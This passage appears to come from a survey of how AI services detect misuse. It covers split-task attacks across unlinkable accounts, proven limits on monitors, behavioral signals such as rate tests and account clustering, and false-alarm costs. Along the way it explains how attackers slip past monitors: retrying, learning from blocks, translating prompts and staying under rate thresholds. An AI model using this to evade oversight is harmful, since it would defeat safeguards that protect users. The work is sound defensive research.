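Analyzing the requests more thoroughly doesn't help with this. Sun and colleagues prove that draft answers, embeddings, summaries from a larger model and a monitor retrained on the traffic would all come out the same in both worlds, because the service derives them from the same requests. Draft answers still help the service decide whether a reply gives away too much, but they contain no evidence about where the reply will go.

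The service could still use a question's popularity to decide whether to block it. Blocking a question about Latin inconveniences hardly anyone if honest readers almost never ask it, but it inconveniences many if hundreds do.

### How many honest requests the service has to block

Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal monitor with the full history of requests, exact labels for every linkable group, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of which piece of a task each request would supply. No real monitor that observes the same traffic can do better. They start with an attacker who fixes a plan in advance and tries each piece once.

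The main assumption is that the monitor cannot tell which of several matching requests is the attacker's. Suppose ten honest readers ask who reads Latin, twenty ask who is left-handed and thirty ask who stayed after dinner, and an attacker who needs all three answers asks each question once. Each of the eleven requests about Latin is then equally likely to be the attacker's. Blocking all eleven stops the attack but denies ten honest readers an answer. Blocking all eleven with a probability of 30% stops the attack 30% of the time and denies three honest readers an answer on average. Blocking the dinner question instead would deny three times as many honest readers an answer for the same protection, so the monitor should block the question that the fewest honest people ask.

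For a set of tasks, the lowest attack success that a monitor can guarantee is

attack success = max(0, 1 − B / D)

B is the number of honest requests that the service is prepared to block, on average, during one attack campaign. Each task has a needed piece that matches the fewest honest requests, and D is the sum of those lowest counts across all tasks. If the novel is the only task, D is 10.

The ideal monitor reaches this limit by making one random draw per campaign. With probability B/D, it blocks every request for the cheapest piece of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

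The researchers' data contains 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests that match some piece of them. Each piece has between 10 and 53 matching requests, and D comes to 1,998, or about 22 per task. If the service may block 1% of the matching requests, B is about 114:

attack success = 1 − 114 / 1,998 ≈ 94%

Even the ideal monitor therefore lets about 94% of attacks through at that limit. To stop them all, it would have to block 1,998 honest requests, or 17.5% of the honest total. More customers wouldn't change these percentages, because doubling the number of honest requests for every piece would double both D and the number of requests in 1% of the honest total.

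Some versions of the problem are a little easier. The formula applies to a service that wants equal protection against every task. A service that only wants to stop as many tasks as possible can start with those that require blocking the fewest requests. It can then stop a quarter of the 91 tasks by blocking 2.2% of the matching requests instead of about 4.4%. The problem is also easier if several harmful tasks need the same piece, because one block then counts against all of them. When the researchers merged 80% of the pieces across tasks, the share of matching requests that had to be blocked to stop every task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

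### When the service recognizes its honest users

The calculation changes a lot if honest users keep coming back. Suppose all the honest questions about Latin come from one school's account, which the chatbot has served for years. A monitor can then block questions from new accounts and allow them from accounts it has seen before. This blocks the attacker, who uses a new account, and the only honest question it blocks is the school's first.

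In the most favorable arrangement of this kind, all the honest requests for a piece come from one stable group. The monitor guards one piece per task, so it blocks one honest request for each of the 91 tasks, or 0.8% of the matching requests, and no attack succeeds. If every honest request instead comes from an account that looks new, the same rule blocks all 1,998 of them, and the share blocked returns to 17.5%. The requests and how the monitor classifies their content are the same in both cases.

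A real service probably falls somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues tried hundreds of random assignments of the honest requests to accounts, with a limit of 1% on blocked matching requests. Attack success had a median of 80% and was between 36% and 91% in nine-tenths of the assignments. The rule's whole burden also falls on newcomers, including honest people who need the service only once.

Repeated attempts remove most of this advantage. If attackers and honest users both try again after a block, up to R attempts for each piece, the limit becomes

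attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)))

Here β is the share of honest requests for the same pieces that the service may block, counting repeats. The share it would have to block to stop every first attempt is d, which is 0.8% in the favorable arrangement and 17.5% when everyone looks new. With β at 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts allowed per piece | Attack success, honest users recognizable (%) | Attack success, every user looks new (%) |
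|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 94 |
| 2 | 37 | 97 |
| 16 | 92 | 99.6 |

To keep a piece from the attacker, the monitor now has to block every attempt. It also has to block every attempt by the honest users it mistakes for attackers, so it uses up its allowance for mistakes much faster. This applies when the service counts each wrongly blocked request as a mistake. If it instead counts honest people who never get an answer, R drops out of the formula and extra attempts make no difference.

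Attackers also learn from each decision what gets through, but the monitor doesn't find out whether the person it blocked was an attacker. In simulations, an attacker that kept to one approach had a median success rate of 47.2%, while one that learned from earlier decisions reached 99.4%.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To find out how close practical monitors come to these limits, Sun and colleagues started with 500 invented programming tasks with an unauthorized purpose, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They used nine to develop the procedure. From the rest, they kept each task that two commercial models refused when given it whole, that a local model without refusals failed to complete alone, and for which a hosted model's answers to separate requests worked once assembled. That left 262 tasks, and the final set is the 91 that had at least ten matching honest requests for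 every piece.

Language models wrote the matching requests, varying the language, setting and style. Automatic tests then confirmed that each answer provided the same working functionality as the attacker's. The researchers added 1.5 million ordinary requests on other subjects, mostly from WildChat.

If the attacker's requests had a distinctive style, a monitor could pass the test by recognizing it. The researchers therefore rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, without changing anything the monitor could observe. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the matching honest requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

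The table gives the results, in percentages, for an attacker who tries each piece once. The policies include adapted versions of several monitors from earlier sections. The first two columns of figures cover tasks similar to those used to develop the monitors, and the last two cover new families of tasks.

| Policy | Similar tasks: attack success | Similar tasks: matching honest requests blocked | New tasks: attack success | New tasks: matching honest requests blocked |
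|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a per-message classifier | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Online clustering | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Sequential monitor with a running summary | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Language model given descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
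| Language model that reads a neutral log of requests | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching of requests to known pieces | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Perfect knowledge of every piece, all users pooled | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

No policy that stayed within both limits did much to stop attacks. At best, attacks still succeeded 97.6% of the time on similar tasks and 99.0% on new ones. Several zeros in the table mean that a monitor could stay within the limits only by blocking nothing or almost nothing. When the new tasks were surrounded by the most honest traffic, every attack succeeded by the second attempt against every policy within the limits.

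The last row is a policy that no service could run, because it relied on the researchers to specify exactly which piece each request would supply. It stopped every attack by treating all users as one person, but it also blocked 22.4% of the matching honest requests. Part of that figure comes from having to decide before later requests arrive. With hindsight, blocking 17.1% would have been enough on the same data. When the policy kept a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked nobody and every attack succeeded.

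The researchers also calculated that a monitor would stop every attack and block no honest users if it knew who combines the answers.

Most of the practical monitors were good at recognizing what a request was for. Five of the eight scoring methods separated the pieces of harmful tasks from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. But the monitors were poor at distinguishing the attacker from honest users who requested the same piece. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, they blocked the attacker's requests a median of 1.03 times as often as the matching honest ones. This is the likelihood ratio for a request being blocked, and it is closer to 1 than the hypothetical 1.1 in the earlier example.

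### How much weight the test can bear

The proofs are stronger evidence than the table because the practical monitors worked under some handicaps. Every matching honest request opened with the same 162 characters, followed by a long passage of background. Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters of a request, so they never reached the question in nearly all of the honest requests. The added text also marked these requests as honest, so several monitors' scores separated them almost perfectly from the original attack requests. Sun and colleagues found the problem and scored the requests again without the added text. The monitors still recognized the pieces of harmful tasks, but did little better than guessing at telling the original attack requests from honest ones. This check covered only the monitors' scores, not the attack success rates in the table.

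The same four monitors all ran on a model with 2 billion parameters, because a planned comparison with a 35-billion-parameter model was too expensive. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used the much more capable GPT-4.1 mini for their version of online clustering. The adapted version of TwinGate read only 64 tokens of each request, though requests typically ran to more than 1,300. A repaired version read more and recognized the pieces better, but it still had no usable setting within the limits. Better models would probably improve several rows of the table, but they could not get past the 94% limit where its assumptions hold.

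Those assumptions are easier to accept for some tasks than for others. All 91 tasks are small programming jobs with a cybersecurity theme, which are easy to check automatically but leave out subjects such as chemistry and fraud. The researchers also made sure that many honest users wanted every piece. That is realistic for a function that sorts files or reads a log, but less so for an unusual laboratory step. If no honest user wants a particular piece, the service can refuse it to everyone without turning away honest users, and splitting the task achieves nothing.

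In Sun and colleagues' own results, when the new tasks had only as many matching honest requests as attack requests, the sequential monitor cut the success of first attempts to 40%, but attack success was back up to 84% by the fifth attempt.

Nobody outside the AI companies can say how often attackers use accounts that cannot be linked. Public collections of chatbot conversations don't record who combines answers elsewhere, or how well a service can connect its accounts, and Sun and colleagues don't claim to estimate either. In the documented cases, Anthropic linked many of the thousands of distillation accounts through payments, timing and technical data, but stolen keys are harder to link because each one leads back to a real company with an ordinary history.

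Research on Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many, gives an older reason to expect that some accounts will stay unlinkable. *ZAPs* (2026), a paper on paying rewards to users of decentralized finance, cites John Douceur's classic result that a system anyone can join can make such attacks expensive but can't prevent them without some outside check on identity. Most AI services have a partial check because they ask for an email address, a phone number or a payment card, though attackers can buy or steal these.

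Even a company that linked all its accounts perfectly could still miss part of an attack because, as Kothamasu and colleagues point out, attackers may use different models for different subtasks.

### Why other studies found detection easier

Several monitors in earlier sections performed far better than anything in this table. The results are compatible because those monitors either had information that Sun and colleagues deliberately withheld or monitored honest users who wanted different things.

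The action-framed monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks, but each of its transcripts contained the whole task. The linkable group and the coalition were the same, so the monitor didn't have to identify which requests belonged together. It also read the agent's actions and tool results. In the example of the sealed chapter, the agent itself opens the file and posts the ending, so the service has a record of the pieces being combined. Sun and colleagues' proof applies when the pieces are combined somewhere the service can't observe.

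TurnGate is a closer comparison, because Shen and colleagues tested it on honest conversations that used the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones. It still had access to the complete conversation, and the honest conversations had different goals from the harmful ones. A student's twenty questions about a chemical can differ as a set from an attacker's, even if some of the questions are the same. Even with that advantage, TurnGate blocked one in six honest conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' buffer had a similar advantage, because it assumes a stable account.

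The online monitor and TwinGate did work across accounts, but they were tested mainly among users whose interests differed from the attacker's. The online monitor had to find pieces of hacking exercises among ordinary programming requests, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say the monitor helps when the pieces of an attack leave enough repeated, related evidence to form a cluster. Few honest users wanted those pieces, so D in the formula was small, and a monitor could block them with little effect on honest users and without knowing who was combining the answers.

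The same difference explains why the studies disagree about whether persistence helps an attacker. In the test by Sun, Li and colleagues, an attacker's failed attempts gave TwinGate more to match later requests against, whereas Sun, Zhao and colleagues found that further attempts favored the attacker. A stored attempt is good evidence that a similar request comes from the attacker when hardly anyone else asks for the same thing. When many honest people do, the request could come from any of them, and a monitor that blocks on resemblance alone will block them too.

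A service therefore can't infer its own detection rate from any of these studies. It would need to know how many of its honest users want the same pieces as attackers, which probably varies a lot by subject. An AI company could estimate this number from its logs more easily than it could work out who is combining answers.

### What would give the service more to go on

The monitor lacks a fact about the world, so a remedy has to supply that fact or change what an attacker can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues list several remedies, including reliable account linkage, payment, reputation, rate limits, privacy-preserving credentials, and narrower permissions.

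Reliable linkage is the most direct remedy. If the service learns that the three accounts asking about dinner, left-handedness and Latin share an owner, it can put their questions in one record, which a sequential monitor can handle fairly well. The link can leave the owner anonymous, but it has to be hard to fake or remove, and it must not join people who only share an office network or a school computer.

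Charging a fee for new accounts or imposing a waiting period limits how often an attacker can start again, although it doesn't identify who is combining answers. For a service that recognizes its honest users, this limit is the difference between 37% and 92% of attacks succeeding in the table of repeated attempts. It matters much less for a service where everyone looks new, because 94% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. If the fee is high enough or the wait long enough, an attacker has to reuse old accounts, which makes requests linkable. Every honest new user also has to pay the fee.

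With scoped permissions, the service gives an account only the abilities that its owner has shown a need for. A company that tests its clients' defenses might get help with attack tools, while a new personal account doesn't. This reduces the number of accounts that can supply a sensitive piece, but makes each one more valuable to steal. The service can also let an agent run code only inside an environment it controls. The pieces then have to come together where a monitor can observe them, although an attacker who needs only text can still copy the answers elsewhere.

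Evidence can also arrive from outside after the fact. A victim's report or a tip from another company may show that certain answers were used in the same operation. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan influence operation did this for Anthropic, which had the requests but had not yet connected them to an operation. Such reports come too late to stop the first attack, but they can show the service which of its past decisions were wrong, feedback a monitor never gets from its own blocks.

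The model already covers timing, routing and payment details, because a service can use them to decide which requests belong to one linkable group. The proofs assume that grouping is given and don't establish how accurate it can become. As a service gets better at using these signals, an attacker has fewer accounts that look unrelated.

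## Monitors that track rate, timing and repetition

Behavioral signals are facts about how someone uses a service rather than what their messages say. They include the timing, network and payment details that help a service link accounts. They matter most when the text provides no evidence. Each of the marketing firm's 5,000 review requests could have come from an honest diner, but a diner would be very unlikely to request forty reviews an hour all night.

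### What a service can record

A service can use each of these signals to look for the firm, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | How it might expose the review firm | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | One account sends 40 requests an hour | A business sends all its customers' requests through one account |
| Hours of activity | Requests arrive at the same pace day and night | A scheduled job runs overnight |
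| Near-duplicate prompts | The same request arrives with a different dish each time | A writing app adds one template to every user's request |
| Order of tool calls | An agent opens a review site, posts and logs out, hundreds of times | A software tester repeats the same steps |
| Shared payment or network details | One card pays for 50 accounts | A university pays for its staff |
| Accounts created together | 500 accounts open within an hour | A company signs up its employees |

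Software that finds near-duplicate prompts has to process their text, but only to measure how similar the prompts are. The order of tool calls can reveal a problem even when every call is normal. For example, a restaurant's booking system accepts bookings and cancellations all day, but an agent that books and cancels the same table 200 times keeps other diners out.

Recent work on language models mostly proposes such signals. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) recommends alerts for excessive requests for code and for unusual hours or volumes of use. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should monitor AI applications as continuously as other deployed software. The threats it lists include "tool-call storms" (floods of calls to tools) and endless loops. There are a few tests, such as Khilar's, but most of the evidence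 on how well behavioral monitoring works comes from older fields.

### Rate limits and the cumulative-sum test

With a rate limit, the service counts an account's recent requests and refuses more once the count reaches a limit L:

allow the next request if requests in the past hour < L

A rate limit on each account still lets an attacker send more requests by using more accounts. If each account is limited to 60 requests an hour, the proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that The Hacker News (2026) reported on could send 1.2 million requests an hour.

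The limit also has no effect on an account that doubles its usual rate from 20 an hour to 40 and stays there. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, can detect this kind of change. Factories use it to find out when a machine has drifted slightly from its setting. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* (2025), part of the manual for a statistics program, recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. After each hour, the monitor updates a running total S:

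S = max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm when S ≥ h

Here x is the number of requests in the latest hour, k is an allowance somewhat above the normal rate, and h is the alarm level. The total never falls below zero, so a quiet night can't offset the busy day that follows it.

Suppose 20 requests an hour is normal, k is 25 and h is 60. The table gives S for three accounts that each send requests at a steady rate.

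| Hour | 24 an hour | 30 an hour | 40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 60 (alarm) |
| 12 | 0 | 60 (alarm) | – |

The account that sends 24 an hour never sets off the alarm, because S returns to zero every hour. At that rate, the marketing firm could get all 5,000 reviews from one account in under nine days.

Engineers judge such a test by its average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. Raising h to 120 would make false alarms rarer but would delay the alarm from the fourth hour to the eighth for the account that sends 40 an hour.

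The monitor can also start S above zero. According to JMP's *One-Sided CUSUM Charts*, this "head start" speeds up detection when a process is off target from the beginning and has little effect otherwise. An AI service could use it for new accounts. If S starts at 30, a new account that sends 40 requests an hour sets off the alarm in the second hour, while S returns to zero after six hours for an account that sends the normal 20.

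The hard part is deciding what is normal. A translator who sends 480 requests a day averages 20 an hour over 24 hours, but if they all arrive in an eight-hour working day, the rate is 60 an hour and the alarm goes off in the second hour. A service therefore needs separate baselines for different times of day and kinds of customers. It can also run the test on other counts, such as near-duplicate prompts per day or the combined requests of a group of accounts.

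### Grouping accounts by shared traits

The test can't catch the firm if it spreads its requests over 500 accounts, so the service first has to find which accounts belong together. @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), the summary of a conference talk, describes how LinkedIn did this. Because a single fake account can look legitimate at first, LinkedIn grouped accounts that shared one or more characteristics, then classified each cluster as a whole as benign or malicious.

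Facebook and Instagram used a system called SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe in detail. It works as follows:

1. It records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint", which is something an attacker has in limited supply or has to target. Examples are an internet address or the page that a customer has paid the attacker to promote.
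2. Two actions by different accounts match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
3. It calculates how similar two accounts are over a period such as a week.
4. It links accounts that are similar enough. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three go into one group.
5. It discards small groups. Facebook's security team set the cutoff at 200 accounts because almost all the accounts in larger groups turned out to be malicious.

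The similarity in step 3 is the Jaccard index, a standard measure of how much two sets overlap:

similarity = matched actions / (actions of first account + actions of second account − matched actions)

Suppose two of the firm's accounts each send ten requests in a week, and eight from each match because they come from the same address within the same hour. The similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67. Two honest coworkers who share an office network and also send ten requests each, but have one match, score 1 / (10 + 10 − 1), or about 0.05.

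In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns. Security staff checked random samples and confirmed that over 99% of the sampled accounts were malicious. In each of the system's five uses, Facebook's other defenses had missed at least 70% of the accounts it found.

These results are from real traffic, but nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. The cutoff of 200 accounts also excludes smaller operations, and would leave out Khilar's simulated distillation campaigns, which had 50 accounts each.

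Cao and colleagues attribute the synchrony partly to money. Attackers run many accounts on a limited number of machines, and their customers set deadlines, so spreading the work out would cost more or bring in less. Distillers face similar pressures. Anthropic suggests that DeepSeek coordinated its accounts partly to get more answers and to get them more reliably.

Cao and colleagues also prove that, with a limit on each account's rate, SynchroTrap caps an attacker's total even if the attacker has unlimited accounts. Suppose the monitor compares accounts over w time windows and each account can perform L actions per window. The total for one internet address or target is then less than

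C(w, w/2) × w × L

C(w, w/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the windows. A week has 168 one-hour windows, so this number alone is about 10⁴⁹. The true limit may be far lower, but the proof doesn't establish one that would matter in practice.

Matching actions across accounts also helps when attackers take over real people's accounts. In a sample of accounts that had installed malicious apps, attackers had gained control of about 64% through malware or deception. Facebook canceled only the actions that matched those of other accounts in the group, which helped protect the real owners' own actions. An AI service has a similar problem with stolen API keys. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes another system that can identify accounts run by networks of infected computers, even when those accounts post nothing malicious.

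### Repeated queries to image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers also had to detect attacks in which each request looks harmless. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can't examine the classifier directly may have to submit thousands of slightly different versions of an image to find one that it mislabels.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that stores each account's recent images. It turns every new image into a list of numbers and measures the average distance to the 50 most similar stored images. If that distance is below a threshold, the detector flags the account, which the service can then cancel. They chose the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary images would trigger the detector 0.1% of the time.

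They tested it with small, low-resolution photographs. One standard attack used an average of 325,200 queries and set off the detector 6,377 times. Another used 14,720 queries and set it off 288 times. The detector flagged each attack about once every 51 queries, which is almost as often as this design allows, because it needs 50 stored images for comparison and clears its memory after each flag.

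Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the detector made them harder to carry out because the attacker would need a new account after each flag. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the detector, the most effective version succeeded 76% of the time and still needed about 97 accounts per success. The defender's costs were small. A user who constantly sent the maximum that Google's image service then allowed, 1,800 queries a minute, would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which would cost about $0.14 a month to store.

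*Blacklight* (2020), which introduced a rival detector, reports that the earlier one catches only a small proportion of an attack's queries and so can't stop a persistent attacker with many accounts. This is consistent with the original results, in which the detector raised one flag per 51 queries, or about 2%. Whether the detector provides enough protection therefore depends on how much accounts cost. A network of 20,000 accounts could be enough for about 200 attacks that use 97 accounts each.

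Later detectors such as Blacklight blocked more attacks, reducing the success rate of the best attacks of the time to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). All of these detectors need a similarity threshold. A looser threshold catches more varied attacks but also flags more honest users, such as a photographer who uploads thirty shots of the same dish.

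These detectors work well because the attack requires many similar queries. Some aggregate harms also require many queries. For example, a rival company must send millions of requests to collect millions of answers, though it can vary them. But a split task may need only a handful of requests, all different, so counts and repetition provide very little evidence of it.

### Rules against coordinated inauthentic behavior

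Social platforms have based some of their rules on behavioral signals. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018, after Russia's Internet Research Agency had used the platform to influence the 2016 US election. Gleicher (2019) explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what such campaigns share isn't provably false and would be acceptable if it came from real supporters. Facebook therefore acted on how the accounts behaved, regardless of who ran them or what they said.

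Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, still applies "agnostic of content or ideology". It defines coordinated inauthentic behavior as a sophisticated operation that depends on false identities and uses adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. An earlier version covered only operations that mainly tried to manipulate public debate, a condition Meta has since removed.

The requirement of false identities matters because honest people also coordinate. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a review of 125 papers, gives protests, boycotts and governments' crisis messages as examples. Most methods in the review resemble SynchroTrap. They connect accounts that share the same post, link or hashtag, often within a time window of one second to a week. These methods can find people who act together, but they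 can't establish whether those people are lying about who they are.

In lesser cases, Meta applies a broader rule, *Inauthentic sharing*, and reduces the reach of pages that artificially boost their views, for example by pushing the same content at high rates through many seemingly unrelated accounts.

It is hard to tell how well this approach has worked. Gleicher reported that Facebook had removed more than 50 networks in a year, but that count leaves out any networks it missed. Mannocci and colleagues note that researchers often have no reliable list of coordinated accounts, so they judge their methods by whether the results look plausible. Most of the studies also cover only Twitter, now X.

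Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, did have labeled examples. They trained a classifier to distinguish disinformation campaigns on Twitter from legitimate communities by their daily patterns of coordination. They scored it by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

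The classifier's F1 score was 0.98 on future activity by campaigns it had trained on but 0.71 on unfamiliar activity, mainly because false positives increased. A monitor with an F1 of 0.71 could, for example, catch 90% of campaign activity but be wrong in about four in ten of its flags. Vargas and colleagues conclude that the method needs more work before large-scale use.

SynchroTrap achieved much higher precision, over 99%, on an easier problem. Facebook could compare IP addresses, which researchers studying public posts usually don't have, and it acted only on large groups. An AI service also has network and payment data, so Facebook's experience may be the better guide for finding large operations.

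### Unusual traffic and harmful traffic

People who defend computer networks have tried for decades to find intruders by looking for unusual traffic. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organizations used these anomaly detectors despite all the research on them. Most relied on detectors that looked for known attacks.

Sommer and Paxson point out that normal network traffic varies enormously, so unusual events happen all the time and most are harmless. A security analyst may also spend hours on a false alarm, whereas a bad recommendation does an online bookshop very little harm. Even a correct alarm may show only that some number is high, leaving the analyst to work out what happened, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. They advise building detectors for specific, well-understood threats.

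SynchroTrap fits that advice. Facebook ran it separately for "likes", photo uploads, logins and other activities, because comparing them all together could have made the results less accurate. A match also gave investigators something concrete to examine, such as a page that thousands of accounts had "liked" in the same hours. An AI service would probably learn more from an alert that 300 new accounts sharing one payment card had sent the same template than from a general score for unusual use.

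### Trade-offs against content monitors

Behavioral signals can still work when a change in wording gets past a content filter. If the marketing firm translates its prompts into Italian, its request rate, working hours and payment card stay the same. Near-duplicate detection is easier to evade this way, because a tool that looks for matching strings would miss the translations, though Clio might catch them. Action-framed monitors also depend less on the user's wording, but they need a transcript of what the agent did.

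Most behavioral monitors also read less of users' private text. A service can count the retired cook's messages without learning about the critic or the hidden messages in the columns. But records of when someone is awake and which network they use are still personal.

But slow or spread-out activity may leave almost no trace. The former employee who posts a negative review of the café every day sends very few requests, and only the content of those requests shows that they share a target.

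Honest heavy users, by contrast, can look like the review firm. If a library has 30,000 catalog entries translated overnight, its requests arrive quickly, at odd hours and in nearly identical wording. A researcher who asks a model the same question 1,000 times to measure how much its answers vary looks just as suspicious. The service also can't tell from the monitor whether a flagged account is collecting training data, producing spam or translating a catalog.

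Even a little information about content can make a count much more useful. In the earlier example, fake-review firms were 500,000 times as likely as honest accounts to ask for more than 500 reviews in a month. Counting those requests requires software that can recognize that they are about reviews. Suppose the service instead counts requests of every kind, and half of the firms but only one in 1,000 honest accounts send more than 500 a month. The likelihood ratio falls to 500. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a firm, the probability that a flagged account belongs to a firm falls from about 83% to 0.5%.

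### When agents make fast, repetitive traffic normal

All of these tests compare an account with a baseline of normal use, and agents are changing what counts as normal. A person who sends 20 requests an hour may hand the same work to an agent that calls the model 300 times an hour, once for each step. In the cumulative-sum example, S would jump to 275 in the first hour and set off the alarm. Raising k to 350 for every account would prevent this alarm, but the service could then no longer detect an account that had doubled its rate from 20 to 40.

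The speed of requests stood out in the GTG-1002 attack, but it is weaker evidence of misuse when many honest customers also run several agents at once. Separate baselines for people and agents would help, although attackers use agents too. An agent stuck in an endless loop, which Zhang and colleagues list as a threat, may simply have a bug.

Repetition also becomes less informative. A popular coding tool may add the same long instructions to every request, which makes hundreds of thousands of unrelated accounts look alike. Many of the studies that Mannocci and colleagues reviewed handle popular posts by giving rare items more weight. A common formula is

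weight = log₂(all accounts / accounts that use the item)

If 500,000 of a million accounts send the coding tool's instructions, sharing them has a weight of 1. If only 500 of the million send a particular prompt, sharing it has a weight of about 11. This weighting reduces false matches from popular tools, but a small company whose 500 employees all use its own template would still stand out.

Network addresses may also become less useful. Cao and colleagues found that some attackers were already working from commercial cloud services in 2013. Legitimate agents often run on such services too, so thousands of unrelated customers may connect from the same data centers. Payment details and account creation times should change less, because an agent doesn't need a new card or account to work faster.

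A service can keep its baselines current by learning them from recent traffic, but that traffic includes any misuse the service hasn't caught. If a tenth of the requests from new accounts already come from distillers, the monitor will treat some of their behavior as normal for new accounts. A baseline from before agents were common avoids this problem but makes the monitor flag many customers who now use agents.

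## False alarms, delay, privacy and the response to a flag

A service's monitors will flag some honest people, however carefully it sets its baselines. Because nearly all users are honest, even a low error rate can produce far more false flags than true ones.

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful sessions. A monitor with 85% recall flags 85 of them. The number of honest sessions it flags depends on its false-positive rate:

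| False-positive rate | True flags per day | False flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | about 100,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 85 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 85 | about 1,000 | 7.8% |

If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the monitor in the top row creates a full day's work for about 2,100 people, and the monitor in the bottom row for about 23. Even in the bottom row, 12 of every 13 flags are raised against honest people.

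### Cheap screening and costly review

A service can reduce this work by checking sessions in stages. An inexpensive classifier screens every session, a language model reads the ones the classifier flags, and staff check those the language model also flags. Suppose the classifier has the 1% false-positive rate from the top row, and the language model flags 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and 1% of the honest ones. Staff then get about 77 harmful sessions and 1,000 honest ones a day, enough work for about 22 people. If the language model costs one cent per session, using it on only the flagged sessions costs about $1,000 a day, compared with $100,000 for all sessions.

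The language model's 1% false alarm rate is probably optimistic, because the honest sessions that reach it already looked suspicious, such as the hospital engineer's questions about intrusions. If it wrongly sent 20% of them to staff, that would be 20,000 honest sessions to check.

Staging also lowers recall, here from 85% to about 77%, because the language model never reviews harmful sessions that the classifier misses. This is a particular problem for aggregate harm. If a per-message classifier does the screening, the pieces of a split task may all score too low to reach the language model, however good that model is at connecting them. The screening stage therefore needs some memory, such as a count of similar requests or a running total of weak suspicions.

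Google uses staged review for most of its own models on Google Cloud. Classifiers check for abuse, and Google may log a customer's prompts, and have staff read them, only if the classifiers detect suspicious activity. This protects most customers' privacy, but if no single prompt looks suspicious, there is no log in which to find a harmful pattern across prompts.

### Acting before, during or after the harm

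The most accurate checks are often the slowest, so a service also has to decide how long it can wait.

| When the service acts | What it can still prevent | What it is too late to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an answer goes out | The answer that completes a split task | Use of the answers already given | Users wait for the check |
| In the middle of an agent's run | The agent's remaining actions | Actions it has already taken | Honest users get half-finished work |
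| Hours or days later | Further outputs, and later attacks by the same people | Use of information the user already has | The service must store conversations |

Of the three options, only checking before the answer can keep the last piece of a split task from the user. It leaves no time for human review, but a second model can check a small share of requests. The online monitor did this and noticeably delayed only about 1% of traffic.

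Halting an agent can prevent a harmful action even after the agent has prepared for it, as with the publisher's agent and the leaked ending. But a mistaken halt can also do damage. If an agent is moving a restaurant's bookings to a new system, stopping it halfway leaves some bookings in the old system and some in the new one, and the restaurant may book the same table twice. A service can limit this damage by pausing only before actions that are hard to undo and letting the agent continue with the rest.

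Later review works much better for harms that depend on many outputs. If the marketing firm requests 40 reviews an hour and staff close its account after 24 hours, it gets 960 of its 5,000 reviews, so the closure can still prevent about 80% of the harm. The retired cook's belief in hidden messages grew over three weeks, so a check the next day would be early enough. Someone who has split a task into three questions already has the answers by the time of the review, but the service can still warn a likely victim or look for the person's other accounts.

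### How long providers keep conversations

Later review and memory across sessions both require stored records. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for consumer accounts, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives those for businesses that use its most capable models. Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers the Gemini API, which developers use to connect their software to Google's models. OpenAI publishes similar terms for its API.

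| Service | What the provider stores | How long | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, for businesses | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days by default | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days by default | November 2026 |
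| Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days | February 2026 |
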